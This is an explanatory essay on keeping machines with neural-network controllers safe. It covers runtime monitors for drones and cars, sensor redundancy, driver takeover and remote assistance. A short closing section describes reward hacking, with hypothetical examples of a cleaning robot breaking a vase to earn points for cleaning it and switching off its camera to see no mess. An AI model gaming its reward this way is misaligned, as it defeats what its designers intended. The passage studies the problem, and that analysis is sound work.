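A neural network that nobody can prove correct can still drive or fly if a simpler program limits what it can do. This program, called a runtime monitor, watches the machine in operation and switches to a fallback, such as braking or landing, when the network is about to break a safety limit. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the fallback, which can be short conventional programs, but not the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents such monitors as a practical complement to testing and proof, particularly where complete verification of a system with learned parts is infeasible.

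### The Simplex architecture, step by step

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts of the classic design, the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller normally operates the machine. It can be a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot. A verified backup controller continuously calculates a safe response, and a verified monitor switches control between the two.

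Suppose that a neural network flies a delivery drone at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted airspace. The backup controller can only brake, at 3 metres per second squared, and hover. Ten times a second, the software goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a command, such as holding the current speed.
2. The monitor calculates where this command would take the drone before the next check, which is 1.5 metres further on.
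3. The backup controller calculates its braking path from that point, which is 37.5 metres long.
4. The monitor adds 3 metres for position error and checks whether the total of 42 metres fits inside the boundary.
5. If it fits, the network's command goes to the motors. If not, the backup controller takes over and brakes.

A drone 43 metres from the edge passes the check. A tenth of a second later it is 41.5 metres away, fails the check, and brakes to a stop 4 metres from the edge. Even if its measured position is wrong by the full 3 metres, it still stops a metre inside the edge. The drone stays inside however bad the network is, because the monitor only lets through commands that leave enough room to brake.

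Many of the best backup controllers are hard to verify too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that verification with checks during operation. The software tests each backup plan before relying on it, and if a new plan fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. The researchers proved that this arrangement is safe and applied it to groups of simulated F-16s. The aircraft never collided, although the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

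Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes how to use it to limit the behaviour of aircraft functions that are too complex to verify conventionally. F-16s have carried a related system since 2014, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if the pilot doesn't react in time, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of replacing the pilot with a neural network. Its safety criteria include an exclusion zone around another aircraft's jet wash.

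Engineers also need to test monitors on real hardware. Farrell and colleagues describe a team that wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. The monitors detected the faults that the team deliberately introduced, but the physical tests also exposed hardware limitations that affected requirements the system had appeared to meet in simulation.

### A safe following distance for cars

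A geofence gives a drone's monitor an exact limit. For cars, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, provided that other road users behave within reasonable bounds. It cannot prevent every crash, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

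One of its rules is not to hit the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *u* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Most the rear car may accelerate while responding | 2 m/s² |
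| *b* | Least the rear car brakes after that | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake, and by then it has reached 21 metres per second. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

If the gap shrinks below *d*, the rear car must limit its acceleration to *a* during the response time and then brake at *b* or harder. The proof that this prevents a collision is by induction. The cars start with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, this response keeps them apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. With several cars nearby, the software calculates the permitted acceleration with respect to each one and applies the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally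 verified the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

The safe gap depends heavily on the braking figures. If the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap drops to 12.8 metres. If a wet road limits its braking to 3, the gap grows to 58.8 metres, so the monitor also needs a reliable estimate of how slippery the road is.

### Four premises behind every monitor

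The safety argument for a monitor rests on four premises:

1. The monitor detects the hazard.
2. Its rule covers the hazard.
3. A safe fallback exists.
4. There is enough time to reach the fallback.

If all four conditions hold, and the monitor and fallback work as verified, the machine avoids the harm no matter what the main controller does. The table shows whether the conditions hold for three machines.

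| Premise | Drone in a geofence | Industrial robot arm | City car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Holds where satellite navigation works | Holds if the scanner covers the whole zone | Depends on recognising people, vehicles, signs and water |
| Rule | Covers leaving the area, but not a wire inside it | Covers people who walk, but not people who run | Covers following and right of way, but no list of hazards is complete |
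| Fallback | Hovering or landing, if the ground below is clear | Stopping, because brakes hold the arm | Stopping, except in places such as a level crossing |
| Time | Holds with a wide enough margin | Holds at the calculated separation distance | Fails if someone steps out just ahead |

Engineers can use measurements to establish all four premises for the drone and the arm, as long as the site stays within the stated conditions. The safety argument for the arm does not apply to a humanoid robot, which has no dependable way to stop safely. Some cars use a person as the fallback, which raises separate problems.

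In city driving, every premise behind a safety monitor can fail. When a Waymo car drove into deep water in April 2026, its software had detected the water but had no adequate rule for it. A car could also obey every rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and still hit a child who jumps into the road from behind a parked vehicle, because RSS lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't do that.

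Detection is usually the weakest premise, because engineers can often repair the others before the machine goes into service. They can add a rule for floods, choose routes with safe places to stop, or lower the speed to gain time. But detecting a hazard on an open street usually requires a neural network, the kind of component that the monitor is supposed to guard against. If the monitor and the planner get their list of objects from the same network, neither the planner nor the monitor's following-distance formula will account for a pedestrian whom the network fails to detect.

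A separate, simpler detector avoids this problem but can cause unnecessary stops. These are tolerable when a laser scanner stops a slow warehouse robot for every object, but not when a car brakes hard for every plastic bag. Researchers are looking for a compromise. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites Perception Simplex, a design that aims for verifiable collision avoidance even when obstacle detection is faulty.

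### From 97 percent accuracy to one error in a billion

The National Academies compare the best image-recognition algorithm they cite, which classifies 97.0 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ (99.9999999 percent success). They conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot reach that baseline alone. Engineers therefore have to design systems that are much more reliable than their learned parts, for instance by adding fault detection, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses).

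An error rate of 3 percent is 30 million times 10⁻⁹, but the two rates do not measure the same thing. The 3 percent is the ImageNet error rate per picture. The National Academies give no unit for the 10⁻⁹, but in aviation such a rate is usually per flight hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, and a 3 percent error rate would be 3,240 errors an hour.

Most of those errors would do no harm, because a car gets many pictures of the same pedestrian and can brake for a person it has mistaken for a statue. The 97.0 percent figure comes from a 2019 paper and is generous, because an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

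A fair comparison needs a common unit, such as failures per dangerous encounter. Suppose a car encounters ten people an hour who would each die if it failed to detect them. A target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour then allows one failure in 10 billion encounters. Matching human drivers, who cause about one death in 3 million hours, allows one failure in 30 million. ImageNet accuracy cannot be converted into failures per encounter, because it doesn't measure how often a network misses the same person in successive images.

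### What redundancy can do

Engineers can combine several imperfect detectors. Suppose that a car has separate camera, radar and lidar channels, each with its own software, and that each misses one hazard in 1,000. The monitor brakes if any of them detects something. If the misses are independent, all three channels miss the same hazard with probability

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that blinds all three channels, such as thick snow on the car. The probability becomes

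0.01 × 10⁻³ + (0.99 × 10⁻³)³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is 10,000 times worse. As with the dust that blinded the warehouse robot's scanners, more channels of the same quality would not help. To stay near 10⁻⁹, the channels could share no more than about one miss in a million.

Redundancy also affects false alarms, which can be dangerous in their own right, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may get hit from behind. If each channel also raises a false alarm in one of 1,000 harmless situations, independently of the others, the voting rule determines which kind of error dominates:

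| Channels needed to trigger braking | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the two-out-of-three rule and show that the whole system errs with a probability of at most 6*cp*² if each channel makes either kind of error with a probability of at most *p*. Here, two channels fail together at most *c* times as often as they would if they were independent. With *p* = 10⁻⁵ per hour and *c* = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Developers could then test each channel over roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of testing the whole system over a billion hours.

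The case for a small *c* is based on physical reasoning, without measurements. Radar works in bad weather, but metal objects can cause it to make errors that a camera would not. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make a camera miss real objects and a lidar report objects that do not exist.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated what happens if such arguments are slightly wrong. For two channels that each fail with a small probability *p*, and whose failures have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both fail is about

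*rp* + *p*²

Under the most favourable assumptions considered, testing a single camera system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between the channels would raise it to about 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy can make a car safer without greatly reducing the data needed to demonstrate its safety.

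### How far camera, lidar and radar errors overlap

Networks that look at the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters or thumbnail photographs, and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 in their mistakes. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation, but using different network designs barely changed it. Showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different sides lowered it more, but not enough to replace direct testing. These were toy tasks, and a camera and a lidar differ far more than two views of a digit.

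Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) compared real sensors in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran one camera detector and one lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The table gives the percentage of objects missed, calculated from their results, and the percentage that both would miss if their errors were independent.

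| Distance | Camera | Lidar | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 47.9 |
| All | 53.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 21.3 |

At every distance, the detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their misses were independent. They still complemented each other, since the camera detector was the only one to find 16.8 percent of traffic cones, which are small targets for a lidar.

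These miss rates are far too high for a safety monitor, but they can be extrapolated to better detectors in two ways. Under 10 metres, both detectors missed the same object 1.8 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. If that ratio held for detectors that each miss one object in 1,000, both would miss about 2 objects in a million. If instead the correlation between misses at that distance, about 0.16, stayed the same, both would miss about 160 in a million. From the farthest objects to the nearest, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.8 and the correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.16, so the true rate for good detectors probably lies between the two estimates. That range is too wide to show whether redundancy is worth much.

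The counts also include objects that posed no danger. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident. By that standard, missing a pedestrian ahead would matter, but missing a car parked across a junction might not.

Cao and colleagues did not test radar, which may be a weak third channel for detecting people. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that the radar on the nuScenes vehicles missed 36 percent of cars and 78 percent of pedestrians. The radar's beams are too wide to pick out small objects well, and it covers only a narrow vertical range. Newer radars may do better, but a sensor that misses most pedestrians cannot supply one of the three factors of 10⁻³.

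Evidence is mixed on whether different types of sensor make errors for different reasons. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance affects pedestrian detection more for cameras than for lidar, while lidar detection depends more on pedestrians' speed and other attributes. That favours combining the two. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object because it is hard for their software to separate from the background. It concludes that using different sensor types reduces such common causes of error but cannot eliminate them.

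Some common causes are unrelated to the scene. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software faults can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and calibration faults can shift where objects appear to be while each sensor still appears to work normally. Engineers can reduce these causes with separate computers, clocks and calibration checks. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* also recommends separate channels, such as one with cameras and another with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely without the other. If a single program merges all the data first, as is traditional, the sensors are no longer independent.

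### The objection that a strict monitor makes the system useless

Alexander and colleagues warned in 2018 that it may be difficult to give a system enough freedom while its monitor provides strong guarantees. In the extreme case, a monitor could prevent every accident by never letting the machine move, but this would leave the machine no freedom to act.

Stricter assumptions about other cars reduce how much traffic can move. If the following-distance rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the safe gap at 20 metres per second would be 65.4 metres instead of 40.4. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. At a junction where a building hides the main road, a monitor that had to allow for a car approaching at any speed would never let the waiting car pull out.

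Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that human drivers do not plan for every physical possibility either. They propose that regulators set reasonable limits, such as the hardest braking to expect from a car in front or the highest speed to expect from a hidden one. This makes the rule usable, but the guarantee no longer holds when someone exceeds a limit. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 metres, and a gap of 40.4 metres may end in a collision. A fleet can measure how often drivers exceed the limits much sooner than it can measure its own death rate, because hard braking is far more common than fatal crashes.

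Designers can also improve the fallback instead of loosening the rule. A car with stronger brakes can follow more closely with no loss of safety, and a drone that brakes harder can fly nearer to its boundary. Another option is to make the monitor intervene more gently. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* contrasts the abrupt Simplex switch with filters that correct the main controller's commands gradually.

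These replies work well when the monitor's measurements are good. A drone that measures its position accurately rarely needs to brake if its planner is competent. They work less well for a car with uncertain perception, because a monitor that brakes on weak evidence stops the car too often, and one that waits for strong evidence may brake too late.

### Which class monitoring falls into

Engineers can build a monitor that keeps a drone whose controller has not been proved safe inside a mapped volume, wherever satellite navigation works and the ground below is clear. The problem remains unsolved where the monitor would have to recognise people or unfamiliar obstacles on its own.

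Engineering can solve safety monitoring for a robot if the robot can stop safely and a simple sensor can detect anything that enters its zone. Monitoring remains unsolved for legged robots beside people, and for household robots when the danger depends on what an object is, such as a power strip under a glass of water.

Engineers can build safety monitors for cars on closed sites and at low speeds, where the car can stop for any object. On public roads, they can also calculate a safe distance to a detected vehicle, but showing that the sensing channels fail independently enough takes substantial resources. Nobody yet knows how to build a monitor that protects people in a city from every error of a driving network that has not been proved safe, because there is no complete set of rules and no detector reliable enough to apply them.

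## Relying on people to take over

When no program can reliably catch a neural network's mistakes in city traffic, designers often give the job to a person, either behind the wheel or at a remote screen. The National Academies note that relying on a person in this way is now common in medical imaging, where software advises a doctor who stays responsible for the patient. They consider this reliance on people generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, which should assure compliance "without human intervention". A safety case that includes a person has to show that the person will notice a problem, understand it and act in time.

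### Three jobs and what each one assumes

| Role | Attention | Understanding | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (SAE Level 2) | Watches the road for the whole trip | Recognises the system's mistake, often without an alert | Sometimes a second or two |
| Driver on call (Level 3) | May look away, but must notice an alert | Can work out the traffic situation after the alert | The warning time, usually several seconds |
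| Remote assistant (Level 4) | Is free when a request arrives | Can judge the scene from a screen | As long as the vehicle can safely wait |

The supervising driver has the hardest job, because a system that fails to detect a stopped lorry won't sound an alert. The remote assistant's job is easier if the vehicle can wait for help.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from an alert or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The mean across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels 85 metres in 2.72 seconds.

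The table gives the average change in take-over time when a study varied one condition and held the others constant. The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Having more time before the danger | +1.35 s |
| Having closed eyes beforehand | +1.19 s |
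| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Getting an alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Getting an alert by sound instead of only by sight | −1.41 s |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so average takeover times partly measure how much drivers hurry. The results also give little information about the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could be much longer than the means, that collisions are outliers, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well.

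The slowest drivers matter most for safety. Suppose individual takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and an illustrative standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 100 would then need more than 7.9 seconds, and one in 1,000 more than 11.7. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss considered 10 seconds an adequate warning, but under these assumptions about one driver in 370 would take longer. If 100,000 cars each requested one handover a day, about 270 drivers a day would respond too late.

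Real drivers may also be slower than participants in experiments. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a laboratory usually expect something to happen, while a car owner may get the first request to take over after months of uneventful driving.

### Attention when nothing happens

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

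Drivers show a similar weakness, and they learn to satisfy the systems that monitor their attention. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires supervision. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Over time, they learned to respond just enough to keep the warnings from escalating while doing other things at the wheel.

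The crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 made this weakness widely known. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither he nor the car braked. The NTSB found that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot. It also concluded that sensing force on the steering wheel was a poor way to check whether a driver was paying attention.

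In Tempe in 2018, Uber's test driver was a professional whose only task was to supervise the car. She was looking at her phone and looked back at the road about one second before the car hit a pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to address their complacency. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car before the crash.

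### Findings on newer supervised systems

Newer cars check the driver's attention with a camera aimed at the face. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways, uses one. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) describes two crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. In San Antonio, the driver was probably distracted by the navigation system. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk, speeding and using a phone. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, and the NTSB found that the monitoring system missed glances away from the road.

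Ford stressed that the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures. This doesn't conflict with the NTSB's criticism, which was about the design. According to CBT News, Ford let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and the board concluded that an updated version of the system would not have prevented the crashes. The NTSB also objected that drivers could set the cruise control up to 20 miles per hour above the speed limit.

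In the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called hands-free driving systems convenience features and said that drivers using them are much more likely than others to focus on phones or screens. That comparison doesn't show how the systems affect the overall crash rate, since they may also prevent some crashes by tired drivers.

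Individual Tesla crashes are also hard to interpret, because knowing that the software was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records that list Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) as engaged, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them. After another Tesla killed a woman in her home in 2026, investigators found that its driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026).

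### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this arrangement tends to fail in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls. Her argument has five main premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch something that rarely changes for more than about half an hour without losing effective attention.
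3. Skills fade without practice, so someone who seldom controls the process does it worse.
4. People learn what state a process is in by controlling it, so someone who takes over suddenly has to work this out first.
5. The automation usually fails in unusual situations, which demand more skill than normal operation.

She concluded that the people behind the most successful automation may need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene.

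Some simple arithmetic shows how better automation can fail to improve safety. If the system makes a dangerous mistake *f* times per mile, and the driver fails to correct a fraction *q* of them, the crash rate is

*R* = *f* × *q*

If a system makes one such mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver misses 1 percent of them, there is one crash every 100,000 miles. The crash rate stays the same if an improved system makes one mistake every 10,000 miles but its driver has relaxed and misses 10 percent.

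Better interfaces help most with the fourth premise. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates take-over alerts with 64.7 percent shorter take-over times and head-up displays with 14.8 percent shorter ones. But the system can alert the driver only if it detects that the driver needs to take over, so it can't warn about a stopped car it fails to detect.

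Driver monitoring addresses the second premise. A good camera can catch a driver looking at a phone, and the car can respond by slowing down or locking the feature for the rest of the trip. That would probably prevent some crashes like the one in Tempe. However, a camera measures where the eyes point, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Stricter monitoring also takes away much of the convenience people bought the system for.

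Practice addresses the third premise, and the one-second improvement on a second take-over suggests that practice works, at least within an experiment. Airlines rely on it heavily. Their pilots supervise automation for hours, but they train regularly in simulators, work in pairs and, at cruising altitude, often have minutes to deal with a problem. A car owner has none of these advantages, although someone who still drives manually every day will not lose basic skills as fast as a plant operator might.

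The most effective solution is to change the division of work so that people don't have to monitor the automation. With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the system monitors for mistakes. This suits both, because software can monitor without the boredom that affects people. Level 4 automation removes the need for anyone to take over at speed.

### How remote assistance works

A driverless car still encounters situations that its software cannot interpret. Seven American companies described how people help from a distance in letters to Senator Edward Markey, which his office published together. In Waymo's letter, a request goes through these steps:

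1. The car's software encounters something ambiguous and sends a question to a pool of agents.
2. An available agent with the right certification receives it.
3. The software keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.
4. Otherwise, the agent answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The software accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the pool.

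This takes seconds on average. Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars and cannot drive them. Its specialists have a tool that can move a car forward at 2 miles per hour if it has stopped next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, but they had never used it outside training. Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, says that its staff can only advise, and that a lorry pulls off the road safely if nobody answers.

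Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Readers can infer little about workload from this ratio without knowing how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to disclose, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Signal delay is a serious problem for remote driving. If the picture takes 250 milliseconds to arrive and the command takes another 250, a car at 30 miles per hour moves 6.7 metres in that half second, not counting the operator's reaction time. At 10 miles per hour it moves 2.2 metres. The companies reported average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and there is no federal limit. A quarter-second delay hardly matters when a person is advising a stopped car, because the person takes much longer to look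 and decide.

Wrong advice is harder to deal with. The companies say their vehicles would reject a dangerous suggestion, but the Waymo in Austin that sent a query about a school bus acted on the wrong answer and drove past the bus. The senator's office sees this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance.

Alexander and colleagues proposed that a system's advice to people is only advisory if those people have an independent way to check it. Applying the same condition to remote assistance explains the failure. A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles it detects, but when it sends a question because its own software can't answer it reliably, it can't check the assistant's answer. In those cases, the remote assistant is making a safety decision, whatever the company calls the role.

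### When many vehicles need help at once

Companies can plan staffing for ordinary days, but a sudden surge of requests can still cause long waits. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars needs help once an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That is enough work for 25 agents, so 70 can handle it comfortably. But if something causes 1,000 cars to request help in the same minute, the 70 agents need about seven minutes to answer them all. The cars that wait longest may block a junction, and after getting an answer they may reach another junction with the same problem.

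On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

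The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That is half the national fleet Waymo reported two months later, so the figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

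Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A company can fix a staffing plan without inventing anything, but the software's need for confirmation also determined how many people the plan required. Waymo now gives its cars information about regional outages so that they need less confirmation. It told city supervisors that it had also introduced a system for prioritising urgent problems, but declined to tell them when it would have more capacity.

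Extra remote agents may not be enough in the next emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and agents cannot help a car they cannot reach. Stalled cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that agents may have to free particular cars in the right order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings called for regulation of remote operations. A regulator could, for example, require a company to show that its whole local fleet can clear the road without human help.

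### One pilot and many drones

Delivery by drone is cheap only if one person can supervise several aircraft. The standard estimate of how many, called fan-out, is

*N* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Here *NT* is how long a drone can fly without attention, and *IT* is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each drone can fly for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can manage ten drones.

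The formula leaves out the time drones spend waiting because the person is busy, is working out what a drone is doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to the model, and the predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67 percent. That would reduce the ten drones in the example to three. Even when the person only had to handle exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36 percent, because operators still lost track of the situation. More automation therefore raises the number of drones one person can supervise, but by less than the simple formula predicts.

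Under the American Part 107 rules, a person needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time. Companies that stage light shows with hundreds of drones have such waivers, but their drones follow a rehearsed programme over a closed area. The Part 108 rule that the FAA proposed in 2025 would replace the individual pilot with a "flight coordinator" who oversees largely automated flights. It would also limit a delivery company with a basic permit to 100 active drones, but that limit applies to the company, not to each person.

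A sudden storm or the loss of satellite navigation can affect every drone in an area, much as the power cut affected the robotaxis. If 20 drones each have ten minutes of battery left and one person needs a minute to help each, ten of them will not get help in time. The number of drones one person can acceptably supervise therefore depends mostly on whether a drone can land safely without help.

### Which class these problems fall into

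Engineering can solve the problem of providing remote help to cars that can move out of the way and wait. Companies know how to measure demand, train staff, duplicate communication links and rehearse for a citywide failure. Engineering can also eliminate abrupt handovers on roads where a car can always reach a safe stopping place. No one knows how to keep a supervising driver attentive for hours, because monitoring can detect some lapses but cannot produce sustained attention. No one knows how to make a person catch every mistake the car misses, either.

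Engineers can make it safe for one person to supervise many drones if each drone can land safely on its own and the ground below is clear. The problem is unsolved when safety depends on that person noticing a fault that triggers no alarm in one drone out of twenty.

Remote help for warehouse robots is an engineering problem because a stopped robot can wait for hours. If a household robot needs someone to watch for its mistakes while it feeds or lifts a person, its safety is as unsolved as that of a car that needs a driver to supervise it.

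## Systems that keep learning and systems that meet one another

When no person can be relied on to catch a machine's mistakes, the machine might learn to correct them itself. Alexander and colleagues put such learning at the hardest end of their 2018 scale, along with encounters between independently designed machines and confidence in new types of computing hardware.

### How a learning robot goes wrong

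Test results apply to the version of the software that engineers tested, but a robot that learns at work keeps changing its software. Suppose a household cleaning robot adjusts its neural network every night, using the day's recordings. A manufacturer with 10,000 such robots would have about 300,000 new versions to test every month.

Robots of this kind usually learn by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) catalogues the dangers, with a cleaning robot as its main example.

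A negative side effect is harm that the reward function does not penalize. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each mess it removes and loses 0.01 points per second. If driving around a vase takes 4 seconds longer than knocking it over, the robot scores 0.04 points more by knocking it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but would also need one for damaging anything else of value in the home.

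The broken vase is also a new mess, so the robot could earn another point by cleaning it up. Earning a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose is called reward hacking. Similarly, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could earn its reward by switching off its camera.

Unsafe exploration happens because a learning robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. A robot that acts ten times a second and picks a random action 1 percent of the time takes 360 random actions an hour.

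Side effects and reward hacking also occur during training before release, but developers then have a chance to find and fix them. Alexander and colleagues found few of the remedies proposed by 2018 compelling and none ready for general engineering use.

### Learning within a safety limit

Safe reinforcement learning scores harm separately from reward. The robot looks for a policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

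maximise *Jᵣ*(*π*) subject to *J꜀*(*π*) ≤ *d*

where *Jᵣ* is the expected total reward, *J꜀* the expected total cost of unsafe events, and *d* the safety budget. No amount of reward can then pay for exceeding the budget. This stops one form of reward hacking, but a vase that is missing from the cost is as unprotected as before.

Many algorithms satisfy the limit only at the end of training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is meant to satisfy it from the first attempt, provided it starts with a cautious backup policy. Before each action, the software adds the penalties so far to a pessimistic estimate of the penalties from taking the action and then switching to the backup policy. If the limit is 10 and the robot has already accumulated 6, an action with an estimate of 3 is allowed because the total is 9. If the estimate is 5, the backup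 policy takes over at once. The real calculation gives later penalties less weight. As the robot collects data, the estimates become less pessimistic and the learning policy gets more freedom.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*J꜀*(*πₙ*) ≤ *d* for every episode *n*

where *πₙ* is the combined policy in that episode. The proof assumes that:

- random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve of known width;
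- the robot's motion, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast they change and how complicated the motion can be;
- the learned model's error bars contain the robot's true behaviour;
- the backup policy stays within the budget for every version of the robot that the engineers' prior knowledge allows.

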